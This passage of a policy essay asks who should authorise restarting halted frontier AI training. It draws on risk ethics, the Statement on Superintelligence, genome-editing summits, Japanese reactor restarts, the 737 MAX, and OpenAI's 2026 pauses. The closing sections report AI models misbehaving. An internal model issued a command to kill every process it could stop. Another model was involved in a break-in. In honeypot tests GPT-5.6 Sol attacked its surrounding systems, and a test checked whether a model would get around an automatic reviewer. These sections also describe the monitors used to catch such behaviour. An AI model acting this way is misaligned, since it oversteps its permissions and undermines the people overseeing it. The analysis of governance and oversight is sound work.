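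A total of expected lives saved doesn't show who benefits and who bears the risk. Suppose resuming training would save 10 million lives through new medicines, which would at first reach only rich countries with a billion people between them. Suppose it would also add a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. That is 8 million expected deaths, so resuming would save an expected 2 million lives overall. But the rich countries would save 10 million lives and lose an expected 1 million, while the other 7 billion people would lose an expected 7 million and gain nothing.

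Economists often call a project worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. After a catastrophe of this kind, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so the compensation would have to come before the restart, for instance as a binding promise to supply the medicines everywhere at cost. Such a promise could make the restart much fairer without changing the risk, and a panel that looked only at safety would have no reason to mention it.

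Control over the decision is just as uneven. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, and even Americans don't elect the people who run these companies. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses the companies of praising democracy while deploying dangerous technology "without the consent of the people". AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that the moral beliefs of AI company staff are far from representative, and that many of them lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. The essay is a polemic, but if it is even partly right, the people best placed to restart training are unusually likely to think that a net gain of 2 million lives is enough to justify doing so.

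### Whether a risk needs permission

A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure the operation would help. Bostrom compared humanity to a heart patient considering surgery, but that patient decides for himself, whereas a few companies or governments would be deciding for everyone. On this view, developers need permission even if the benefits outweigh the risks, though a favourable balance gives them a good case when they ask for it.

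Applied strictly, this principle would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives to the shops slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way without their consent. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against having risks imposed on us, unless someone can say how large a risk must be before the right applies. There is no agreed threshold, but people who want frontier training to require consent don't need an exact one if they can show that the danger is well above what society lets a driver or a power station impose.

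To get around the problem, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and many of them drive, so traffic can pass this test without anyone's explicit consent. The restart in the example would fail because 7 billion people would get only the danger.

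A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* objected by asking whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had scientific consensus and public support before people developed it. Very few have. But cars killed people gradually enough for governments to respond with driving tests and seat belts, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no time to respond. A few technologies did also get formal permission first. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 to allow mitochondrial replacement, a fertility treatment that prevents some inherited diseases by using part of a donor's egg.

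### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the best-known demand for public consent to AI, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". Under the statement, public support is therefore a separate condition from expert agreement on safety.

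The prohibition would stop a frontier training run only if the run might produce superintelligence, and the campaign's documents define superintelligence in two different ways. The Statement's introduction refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". A model could meet the press release's definition years before it met the Statement's, so the wording could determine when a halt begins.

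The signatories disagree about much else. Hardin lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Others include Steve Wozniak of Apple, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the statement would only require adequate safety measures and was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures within weeks. By July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

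People who sign a petition choose themselves, so the institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, taken between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In its headline figure, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The full results, in Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30% said never. So nearly half of the 64% did not agree with lifting the prohibition once the Statement's conditions are met. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they wanted development to proceed through normal business or as fast as possible, and 16% were ambiguous.

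If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone acted on what they had told the pollsters, the 34% who wanted proof would join the 16% already in favour. A restart might then have the support of half the country, or about two-thirds if everyone who gave an ambiguous answer agreed too. Nobody has said whether two-thirds would count as "strong".

The campaign also claimed more than the poll could support. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, because only 5% had chosen development "as quickly as possible". But his 95% includes the roughly 11% who were happy to leave development to normal business. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that "we did", though the poll covered only 2,000 Americans.

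### Could the two conditions be met?

The scientific condition is hard to meet because it requires that superintelligence "will be done" safely. Experts would have to predict how companies and governments will behave, as well as judge whether a safe method exists. They would also have to agree on what "safely" means. Mowshowitz, who signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, scientists could not meet their condition without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, which is one of the things the public ought to decide under the other condition.

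The Statement doesn't say who would declare that a consensus exists. The UN's scientific panel could report how far experts agree, but its mandate stops it from recommending a restart. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a scientist for this purpose and what share of them must agree for the consensus to be "broad".

The public buy-in condition has the same gaps, and it also doesn't specify which public must agree. It is also easier to manipulate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, recalls colleagues saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or people would be angry and not let them build it. A company with a large advertising budget might meet the condition without making anything safer.

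Neither scientific consensus nor public support would be enough alone to lift the halt. If consensus were enough, experts would be choosing the acceptable risk for everyone, and people worried about jobs or the concentration of power would have no say. With only public support required, an enthusiastic public could approve a training run that its designers had good reason to fear. Requiring both avoids these problems but gives experts and the public a veto each, and people who think superintelligence should never exist would have a reason to withhold their support whatever the evidence.

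One critic Mowshowitz quotes is Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Ball thought the Statement was easy to sign only because it was vague. He argued that any precise version would need a global body with enormous power to enforce it, and that without one somebody would build superintelligence anyway. He said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build it, but the "until proven safe" part worried him because he couldn't see how the research needed to prove safety could continue. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

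The writer Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement is useful because it shows people how many others share their concern, and specific plans can come later. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. Tegmark's comparison is useful for starting a prohibition but less so for ending one. Nobody needed to know when child labour could resume, but the Statement leaves open that work on superintelligence might, so its supporters will eventually have to define the conditions.

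### What happened to the conditions for genome editing

Scientists had already set a similar pair of conditions for heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington considered whether doctors should ever use it. David Baltimore, who had kept the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda at Asilomar, chaired the organising committee, and Paul Berg was a member. The committee concluded in *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015) that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

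The requirement for societal consensus lasted three years. He Jiankui announced the birth of his gene-edited twins just before the second summit, held in Hong Kong in November 2018, and the organisers condemned the experiment. But the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also said it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps leading from laboratory research to clinical trials. The organisers now asked only for "attention to societal effects" and expected public acceptability to vary from place to place.

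Within weeks, the presidents of three national science academies wrote in *Science* calling for "broad scientific consensus" instead. Françoise Baylis, a philosopher who helped write the 2015 conditions, and the campaigner Marcy Darnovsky noticed the change in wording. In The Hastings Center's *Scientists Disagree About the Ethics and Governance of Human Germline Editing*, they accused the presidents of claiming that like-minded scientists had the authority to decide whether to go ahead.

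An international commission of 18 experts then worked out the technical condition in detail. The Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020) explains that doctors could not begin a pregnancy until a biopsy had found the intended edit in every sampled cell and no sign of unintended edits. The first uses would be limited to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no other chance of having an unaffected child of their own. Doctors would follow the children into adulthood, and an international panel would judge whether the laboratory evidence was good enough.

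The commission recommended "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided, but how to hold that dialogue was outside its remit (National Academies, *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2020). Dialogue is a weaker requirement than consensus, since a government can hold a dialogue, find that most people object, and proceed anyway. Scully (2020), in *Heritable human genome editing*, noted that other commentators had called the division between technical and social questions artificial, but she thought the commission had at least taken a step towards recognising the social ones.

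At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers reconsidered whether anyone should use heritable editing at all. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) called it "unacceptable at this time". The minimum conditions for its use were reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, legal approval, and rigorous oversight. The Center for Genetics and Society opposes heritable editing, and its *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit* complained that societal consensus was still missing and that organisers had been "furiously backpedaling" from it since 2015.

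The critics are right about the wording. Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues, who run public dialogues in the Netherlands, describe the same shift in *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* (2024), from asking whether to use the technology towards setting conditions for its use. But legal approval is a real public condition too, and it is easier to check than consensus. Lawmakers kept the halt in place even as the scientists' public condition weakened. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk's *Just do it?* reports that 70 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos, and that none expressly allows them.

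The technical condition grew more detailed partly because scientists had the job of working on it, with laboratories, data and a commission to support them. No institution was responsible for finding out whether society agreed. The same could easily happen with AI, because companies and governments already pay people to test models, but nobody has the job of measuring public agreement.

Some people also thought the public condition could never be met. In The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*, the bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman argued that people will never agree about the moral status of embryos, or about which diseases are serious enough to justify editing. Baylis replied there that societies had reached consensus before, for instance on the rule against growing human embryos in research beyond 14 days. She expected any such consensus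 to be fragile, and two years later the main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its support for a strict 14-day limit. Baylis added that "safe enough" is as subjective as "broad consensus", so someone will have to defend both thresholds.

In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives the lack of ethical consensus as a reason, along with safety, and says that the question is "not just for scientists". The organisations' members treat patients with edits that children don't inherit, so a moratorium restricts little of their work and protects their field from a scandal. Undark (2026) describes three start-ups that had considered using embryo editing in pregnancies,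 one of which has since closed. The organisations repeated their call in November 2025, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects their opponents' argument that editing should proceed because "the technology is ready".

By August 2026 the public condition had returned in almost its original form. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) wanted the moratorium to last until legal and ethical frameworks exist and society "reaches a consensus".

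### Ways of asking the public

Survey answers depend on the questions asked. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a survey published in July, found mixed views about AI's implications. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast and has mixed views about its implications could still want a particular training run to resume, or want it stopped for good.

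The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll with the same limitation. In it, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe, so many people must have supported both. When asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, so some of the public would apparently like to return the decision to experts.

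People may also answer differently once they have heard the arguments. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents a briefing and the strongest case on each side, all checked beforehand by experts from both sides. A survey like this could test whether informed people support a specific restart proposal, given its estimated risk and expected benefits, but 1,200 respondents have no authority to accept a risk for anyone else.

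Citizens' assemblies go further, because a small group spends days questioning experts and debating, much as the Cambridge review board did. This can show why people object and which safeguards would change their minds. The result depends heavily on who takes part and what they hear. In 2022 a British citizens' jury on embryo editing voted to ask the government to consider changing the law. All its members had personal experience of genetic conditions, which gave them a strong claim to be heard but meant they could not speak for the whole country. Geuverink and her colleagues want participants "to agree and disagree more precisely" rather than reach a verdict, and they leave the decision to elected politicians.

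A referendum produces a decision that governments find hard to ignore. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than three million, and the plant never opened. But Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. The narrow result also shows why a rule that requires "strong" support should define it with a number. Under such a rule, a narrow win for the plant's supporters would not have been enough to open it.

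Legislatures can authorise a restart, attach conditions to it and reverse it later, and voters can punish them for a bad decision. For mitochondrial replacement, the British regulator consulted the public and an expert panel reviewed the safety evidence before Parliament voted. Clinics then needed a licence for each case. The 2020 commission recommended this process as a model for genome editing. It could also work for AI, because members of parliament would vote on a published safety finding that they didn't have to write themselves. The process doesn't require consensus, since mitochondrial replacement was approved even though 128 members voted against it.

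All these methods work within a country. Japan seeks the agreement of local leaders before restarting a nuclear reactor, but a training run that could kill everyone puts people in every country at risk. The UN General Assembly could vote on a restart, although it gives Tuvalu and India one vote each and cannot bind the United States or China. A treaty ratified by many national parliaments would come closer to worldwide consent. It could also guarantee the 7 billion people in the earlier example a share of the medicines before anyone resumed training.

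## What a regulator certifies when it allows a restart

Before a Japanese reactor restarts, a regulator checks whether the plant meets a written standard, and local leaders decide whether to accept the restart. Calling the plant safe goes further than finding that it meets the standard, because it implies that the standard covers the dangers that matter and leaves an acceptable amount of risk. Permission to operate also depends on what the electricity is worth and who has agreed to live with the danger.

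A car that passes its annual inspection meets the rules on brakes and tyres. It may still have a fault that inspectors don't check for, and a fourteen-year-old still isn't allowed to drive it. Few people think that passing inspection rules out every fault or settles who may drive, but they tend to miss the same distinction when a government wants to end a halt on AI training.

### Japan's new standards

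Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Japan's New Regulatory Standards for Nuclear Power and Reprocessing Plants* (Katsuta, 2017) describes the system that replaced it. An independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) began work in September 2012, and its new standards took effect in July 2013. The standards required operators, including those of plants already licensed, to plan for stronger earthquakes and higher tsunamis and to prepare for severe accidents that damage the reactor core.

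How long a nuclear plant may run without a piece of safety equipment depends partly on physics and partly on how much a country will spend for a little more safety. In its standards, the NRA gave pressurised-water reactors five years to install some equipment that boiling-water reactors, the Fukushima type, needed sooner, including filtered vents. These release gas through a filter before the pressure can break open the vessel around the reactor. The NRA reasoned that pressurised-water reactors have larger vessels, which are less likely to fail. Katsuta objects that France, Germany and Sweden had fitted vents to reactors of either type.

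Kyushu Electric applied to restart its Sendai plant, in southern Japan, on the day the standards took effect. On 16 July 2014, after 62 review meetings, the NRA published a draft report finding that Sendai's two reactors complied. Even finding that they complied required judgment. The plant is 53 km from the Aira caldera, a giant volcanic crater. The company estimated that the caldera erupts catastrophically about every 90,000 years, most recently 30,000 years ago, and argued that the company could predict an eruption. The NRA accepted this, although many volcanologists consider such prediction impossible.

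### Who called Sendai safe

The NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, would not call the plant safe. WISE International's *Japan's nuclear power restart debates* quotes him as telling reporters that the "assessment does not guarantee safety" and shows only that the plant meets the standards. He added that a restart depended solely on agreement among residents, municipalities and others concerned.

On the day the draft came out, the government's spokesman, Yoshihide Suga, said that decisions about safety were left to the NRA's expert judgment and the decision to restart to the operator, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2014). He said this was better than having the government make arbitrary decisions, and added, "The Government will bear responsibility for safety." The government was therefore relying on the NRA to certify safety,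 which the NRA had declined to do.

Takuya Hattori, who headed the nuclear industry's association, moved from "meets the standard" to "safe" across two messages about the same policy. In July, in *川内原子力発電所 1、2 号機の適合性審査の進捗に際して* (2014), he quoted the government's energy plan as promising to restart plants that the NRA found to conform to its standards. In September, in *川内原子力発電所１，２号機の審査書の了承にあたって* (2014), he described the policy as restarting plants whose safety had been confirmed. World Nuclear News, a trade publication, made the same change in *Safety approval for first Japanese reactor restarts*, reporting that the NRA considered the reactors "safe for operation".

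In *川内原発の再稼働に反対する声明*, the Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom, which opposed the restart, complained that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe was citing the "world's strictest safety standards" while Tanaka insisted that he had reviewed conformity rather than safety. The association called this a return to a system in which nobody is responsible.

Tanaka had a good reason for his wording. Before 2011, many people in the industry believed that a serious accident could not happen, an idea the Japanese call the "safety myth". According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, he kept repeating that nuclear power is "not absolutely safe" so that his agency would not fall back into that belief. But "safe" can also mean that a risk is low enough to accept, and in that sense the NRA did certify something. Its 2014 summary, *九州電力 川内原子力発電所 設置変更に関する審査結果について*, describes the review as checking that a plant provides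 the level of safety the law requires for operation. Tanaka also wasn't entirely consistent. NDTV reported that he told a newspaper shortly before the restart that a disaster like Fukushima "will not occur".

The gap was mostly on the ministers' side. Suga mentioned that Japan was spending almost 4 trillion yen a year on imported fuel to replace power from its reactors. A government could weigh the benefit of avoiding that expense against the remaining chance of an accident, but he did not tell reporters that ministers had done so and accepted the risk. Rees-Mogg at least said this about fracking, and if Suga had said it about the reactors, voters would have known whom to blame.

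A member of the public who accepted every calculation but thought the electricity wasn't worth the danger had no official place to say so. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) invited comments on its draft report but asked only for "scientific and technical" ones, according to *Public Comments for the Draft Report*, by the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center. The NRA received more than 17,000 comments and finalised the report on 10 September 2014.

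### Consent by custom

No Japanese statute requires an operator to get local consent before a restart, but by custom operators wait for it. For the Sendai plant, this meant consent from the host city, Satsumasendai, which agreed in October 2014, and from the governor of Kagoshima prefecture, who agreed in November. Katsuta reports that eight neighbouring cities and towns asked for a say and didn't get one, although part of one is only 5 km from the plant. Satsumasendai received more than $12 million a year in grants from the operator, so the people whose consent counted were also among those who gained most.

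The governor, Yuichiro Ito, told the prefectural assembly that Sendai's safety had been ensured, which Tanaka had refused to say. Ito also made safety decisions himself. Emergency plans were supposed to cover everyone within 30 km, but he declared that 10 km was enough for hospitals and care homes, which cut the number of institutions needing an evacuation plan from 244 to 17. The NRA's review did not cover evacuation plans, so a plant could meet the standard even if the people around it had no workable way to leave. In 2021 a court in Mito barred another plant, Tokai No. 2, from operating because it lacked workable evacuation plans.

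Before Sendai's first reactor restarted in August 2015, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority had confirmed that it met the safety standards, and the governor had given local consent. The legal decision to restart was the operator's, and Japanese law would make the operator pay for any accident. But Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had been able to pay for its accident only with the state's help, so taxpayers were carrying part of the risk of a restart, and no minister had openly accepted that risk for them.

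Courts then had to decide whether meeting the standard was enough. In March 2016 the Otsu District Court ordered Kansai Electric to stop two reactors at its Takahama plant, although the NRA had cleared both. One was running, and the company shut it down the next day. The residents who had sued lived in neighbouring Shiga prefecture, whose governor had no right to refuse the restart. The judges held that the company had not adequately shown that the reactors were safe, and they doubted that the new standards were sufficient while investigators were still studying the causes of the Fukushima accident. In March 2017 the Osaka High Court reversed the order. It found the standards reasonable and expected residents to show a flaw in the standards or the review. Both reactors were running again by June.

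The two courts had the same NRA findings but put the burden of proof on different sides. The Otsu court heard people whom the consent process had left out, which seems to me its best justification. But judges are not well placed to review engineering. When a court in Fukui issued an earlier order against Takahama in 2015, Tanaka pointed out that the court had put some of the plant's water supply equipment in the wrong class for earthquake resistance.

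### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO also owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata prefecture, the largest nuclear plant in the world. Its restart took much longer than Sendai's.

| Step | Sendai 1 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |
|---|---|---|
| NRA clears the reactor's design | September 2014 | December 2017 |
| Governor consents | November 2014 | November 2025 |
| Reactor starts | August 2015 | January 2026 |

Part of the delay came from the regulator, which was judging the company as well as the reactor. In July 2017 Tanaka told TEPCO's managers that an operator unwilling to take the lead in cleaning up Fukushima had no right to resume running reactors, according to *Japan's nuclear safety chief raps Tepco's attitude on Fukushima No. 1 crisis* (The Japan Times, 2017). His agency still cleared the design that December. It later banned TEPCO from operating the plant after inspectors found flaws in its protection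 against terrorists, and lifted the ban at the end of 2023. A plant's design can therefore meet the standard while its operator is unfit to run it. Similarly, an AI company with excellent test results could be unfit to resume training because its security is careless.

Consent took almost two more years. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi agreed in November 2025, although a survey that September had found about 60% of residents opposed and 37% in favour, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Kashiwazaki Kariwa 6 reboots after delay*. One reason he gave was the national government's policy of promoting nuclear power. He also mentioned that TEPCO would contribute about 100 billion yen (roughly $640 million) to the prefecture over ten years, according to Nuclear News' *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*. The prefectural assembly, which had rejected a petition for a referendum in April,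 backed him on 22 December by passing a resolution of confidence, so its members did not have to vote on the restart by itself.

TEPCO started the reactor on 21 January 2026, stopped it the next morning, and began commercial operation in April. According to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*, the company has until September 2029 to complete some of the anti-terrorism measures. A regulator can therefore certify that a plant meets the standard when the operator has only promised to meet part of it later.

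The political decision behind this restart was clearer than the one behind Sendai's, because an elected governor and assembly both endorsed it. But Hanazumi relied on national policy, and that policy relied on the NRA, which had still certified only conformity with its standards.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators ended a halt differently. In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did so a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited until 13 March, when it had evidence of a possible link between the accidents.

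The cause was software called MCAS, which Boeing had installed to meet a standard. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward, so in some unusual manoeuvres the control column felt lighter than the rules allow. MCAS corrected this by pushing the nose down. But it relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. EASA's flight tests later confirmed that the aircraft needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules but could fly and land safely without it.

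Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to pull the nose up. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the changes (FAA, 2020). On 17 November 2020, it found that the new design complied with its regulations, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The next day the head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, signed the order lifting the ban. He had flown the aircraft for two hours in September. The flight added little evidence, but it made clear that he was answerable for the decision. Airlines still had to modify each aircraft and retrain their pilots before flying passengers.

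The FAA and EASA were both willing to say that the MAX met the standard, was safe and could fly. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, called the aircraft "truly safe" in the foreword to the agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Neither regulator could rule out another crash, just as Tanaka could not rule out another meltdown, but people in aviation had largely agreed on what "safe" meant long before the accidents.

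The FAA's main safety criteria for aircraft systems date from 1970, according to its *System Safety Assessments* (2024). A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. The regulator and the manufacturer also agreed that engineers would show this by listing the possible failures, tracing what each would lead to, and checking their assumptions in simulators and test flights. American law requires the FAA to set minimum standards for safe flight, and the agency's rules require it to check both that an aircraft complies and that it has no unsafe feature. Under an international convention, each country then decides whether aircraft on its register may fly.

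Agreement on method allowed the FAA to rely on evidence that would look thin by itself. Only four airline crews took part in one important set of simulator tests, and each faced at least four of seven failure scenarios. Even if all four crews coped, that result would be statistically consistent with half of all crews failing. The tests were useful because they checked an analysis that engineers already knew how to do, based on a long record of how pilots and aircraft behave. Four successful trials of a new AI model would show almost nothing, because no comparable analysis exists.

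Regulators still disagreed. EASA (2020) required the same changes to the aircraft as the FAA, but it explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning, which shakes the control column and could distract them. It also temporarily banned some high-precision landings. The American and European differences were narrow enough to write into a flight manual. By the time EASA lifted its ban on the aircraft on 27 January 2021, it had agreed on follow-up work with Boeing, including a study of the cockpit alerts within a year. China didn't approve the modified aircraft until December 2021. All the regulators had received identical data from Boeing, so the differences came from how they judged it and how cautious they wanted to be.

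The settled standard had not prevented the crashes. Both regulators had approved the original MAX in 2017. Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation as less serious than it was, so the rules allowed a less rigorous analysis. The later review also found wiring that had never complied with a 2007 rule. A finding that an aircraft meets the standard is only as reliable as the people who check the aircraft, so this time the FAA made every compliance finding on the MCAS changes itself instead of delegating some to Boeing.

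"Safe" also covered less than many passengers probably assumed, because the FAA had reviewed the aircraft's design and explicitly left out matters such as airline maintenance. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because factory workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The fault was unrelated to MCAS, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft because of it.

### What specialists need before they can certify a restart

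Regulators blamed the MAX crashes mainly on how Boeing and the FAA had applied the rules, so they could correct the aircraft and judge it by the existing standard. Fukushima discredited both the rules and the regulator, so Japan had to replace both. The NRA could check reactors against its new standards, but many people had never accepted that a plant meeting those standards was safe enough to run. A government can leave a restart decision to specialists only to the extent that a political body has already set the standard and the public more or less accepts it. Where no political body has set one, specialists either choose the standard themselves or, like Tanaka, decline to say whether a restart is safe.

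For frontier AI training, most of the standard does not exist yet.

| What a standard has to settle | Airliners | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator reviews | A fixed design, with approval needed for changes | A model that does not exist yet |
| Which failures count and how serious they are | Shared classes, from minor to catastrophic | Mostly each company's own list of dangerous abilities |
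| How rare the worst failures must be | Extremely improbable | No agreed limit |
| What counts as evidence | Accepted analyses, simulator tests and test flights | Tests of abilities and safeguards, but no accepted test of a model's intentions |
| Who can refuse permission | A national regulator | In the halts so far, the company itself |

Setting the missing limit and the classes of harm requires a political decision, which a legislature could make fairly quickly if it wanted to. Developing an accepted test of intentions requires research, which a vote can't replace. OpenAI's promise to resume once it was "confident" in its safeguards left both the political and the research gaps open.

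The first row of the table may be the hardest to fill. Because there would be no finished model to examine, the standard would have to apply to the training run. It might limit how far a run may go beyond the last model testers had studied, require pauses for new tests, and specify which results would stop the run. It would also have to specify who may run the system, since a review of the reactor alone could easily have missed TEPCO's lapses.

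Writing such a standard could take years. An expert group recommended consistent criteria for aircraft safety assessments in 2010, after earlier groups had disagreed. EASA adopted them in 2020 and the FAA issued its version in 2024, even though both were revising rules that engineers had used for decades. AI models change much faster than airliners, so a standard that took fourteen years would probably be useless by the time it was finished.

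A government could start with the harms that testers understand best, such as cyberattacks. It could limit what a model may be capable of without certain safeguards, and let specialists certify whether a developer complies. The certificate should read "meets the standard for cyberattacks". If a minister announced it as proof that training was safe, the specialists would have to correct the minister in public, as Tanaka did.

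## How the AI halts of 2026 were lifted

When OpenAI stopped and resumed work on its most advanced models in 2026, no regulator had written a standard for resuming, so the company decided for itself when it was ready. It made that decision three times between early summer and October: for a model that only its own staff could use, for training it had stopped after the Hugging Face break-in, and for nearly all its frontier training after another incident in September. In June the US government also ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, for quite different reasons.

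### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

The first halt applied to the use of a model, not to training. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the company was making limited internal use of a model built to work on hard problems for long periods. It withdrew access because the model failed in ways that the usual tests had missed. In one case that IT Brief New Zealand describes, the model found some stuck programs and issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out and never ran.

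OpenAI used these failures to build new tests and a new monitoring system. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. When it disclosed this several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access.

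The replay was a sensible check, but OpenAI had designed the new safeguards around the same failures it replayed. The weeks of real use were better evidence because nobody had chosen the situations in advance, but that evidence came only after OpenAI had restored access. The company defends this order by arguing that tests before deployment are essential but miss behaviour that shows up in use, so it is better to start small, stop when something goes wrong and fix it. This is a good argument when the worst likely outcome is some damage to the company's own computers.

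A day after describing the new safeguards, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had left those safeguards off in the evaluation that led to the break-in, to measure how well its models could hack. Its finding that the safeguards were good enough therefore applied to one use of its models but not to another that turned out to be more dangerous.

### The two-week pause and the largest run

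After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs and also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never before paused AI development over safety. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had done so because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability.

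OpenAI restarted work in stages. It explained that it first restored a more limited and secure way for models to run code, then examined each piece of work separately. Some work resumed under the new controls, and some needed further changes. OpenAI required stronger barriers between its models and the internet. It also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier flagship, used tools. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 18 August a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to the more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research first, which made sense because it needed that research to decide about everything else.

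The largest planned run was also still on hold that day. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. This fits a policy of approving each training environment separately. A treaty that allowed small runs and banned large ones would have produced a different result.

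In the same announcement, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Three and a half weeks earlier, it had only been unable to rule this out. Like the American agencies that lifted the vaccine pause in 2021, OpenAI was more convinced of the danger when it resumed than when it stopped. Resuming can be reasonable in such a case if the safeguards have improved by more than the estimated danger has grown.

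OpenAI offered some evidence that they had. When testers tried to get Astra to help with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built "honeypot" tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which gave a model a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had denied it permission for an action.

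These are large improvements, but they are mainly evidence about whether Astra was ready for release. The run that OpenAI restarted was for future versions of Astra, which nobody could test yet. The announcement also doesn't include the number of honeypot tests, so readers can't use the rule of three to convert "never" into an upper limit on the failure rate. OpenAI told the public that the new requirements for the training run itself were in place, but did not say how well the controls had to work.

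### The September pause

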